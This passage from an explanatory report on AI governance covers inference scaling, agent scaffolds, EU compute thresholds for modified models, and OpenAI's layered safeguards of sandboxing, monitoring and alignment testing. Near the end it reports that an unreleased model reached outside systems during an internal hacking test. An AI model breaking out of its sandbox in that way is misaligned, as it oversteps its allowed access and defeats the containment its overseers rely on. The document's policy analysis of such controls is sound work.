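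The experiments with games support the part of Gwern's argument about computation. Tree search, which concentrates on the most promising moves, made the same chess network almost 1,600 Elo points stronger. The language-model results are more mixed. Agent loops greatly improved performance on some tasks, but larger budgets hardly helped with medical conversations, and scaffolds sometimes made results worse. The incentive to turn a bounded model into an agent therefore probably varies by task.

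Gwern's argument is about what people will want to do, and it doesn't show that everyone will be able to do it. Drexler's services and the Scientist AI could still be safer than agents as long as their operators control the weights and the surrounding software. The disagreement is strongest over open-weight models, because one capable outsider can write an agent loop and publish it for others to use.

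### Rules for modified models

Many AI rules use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that growth in inference compute could undermine this approach, because two models with the same training compute could have very different abilities depending on how much compute people use to run them.

On the other hand, Ord points out that if the best results require a great deal of computation for each answer, published or stolen weights are less useful to someone who can't afford to run them at that level. This would make a compute limit more durable in practice, at least against outsiders with little money. But Ord distinguishes inference for customers from inference during training, where a developer can train a model on the results of its own long computations. An outsider could do the same to get a model that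 needs less computation for each answer.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the original is in the highest-risk class and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

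Almost none of the fine-tuning described so far would come close to the threshold. The s1 experiment used one H100 processor for about seven hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the experiment used at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold for a highest-risk model whose original training compute is unknown. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute, which is also far below a third. A scaffold uses no training compute, so the rule doesn't apply to it. In practice, this leaves the original developer with most of the responsibility for foreseeing what others might do.

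OpenAI's policies show how a company can rely less on inability as its models improve. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Below those thresholds, the company can rely mainly on what the model can't do. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "High" risk and relying on layers of safeguards, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025).

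In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

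OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

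These are mostly control and trustworthiness arguments, which suit models that could do serious harm if unrestricted. They work only while OpenAI runs the model itself. When it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it had to argue from inability, so before the release it fine-tuned the model for dangerous tasks to test how capable others could make it.
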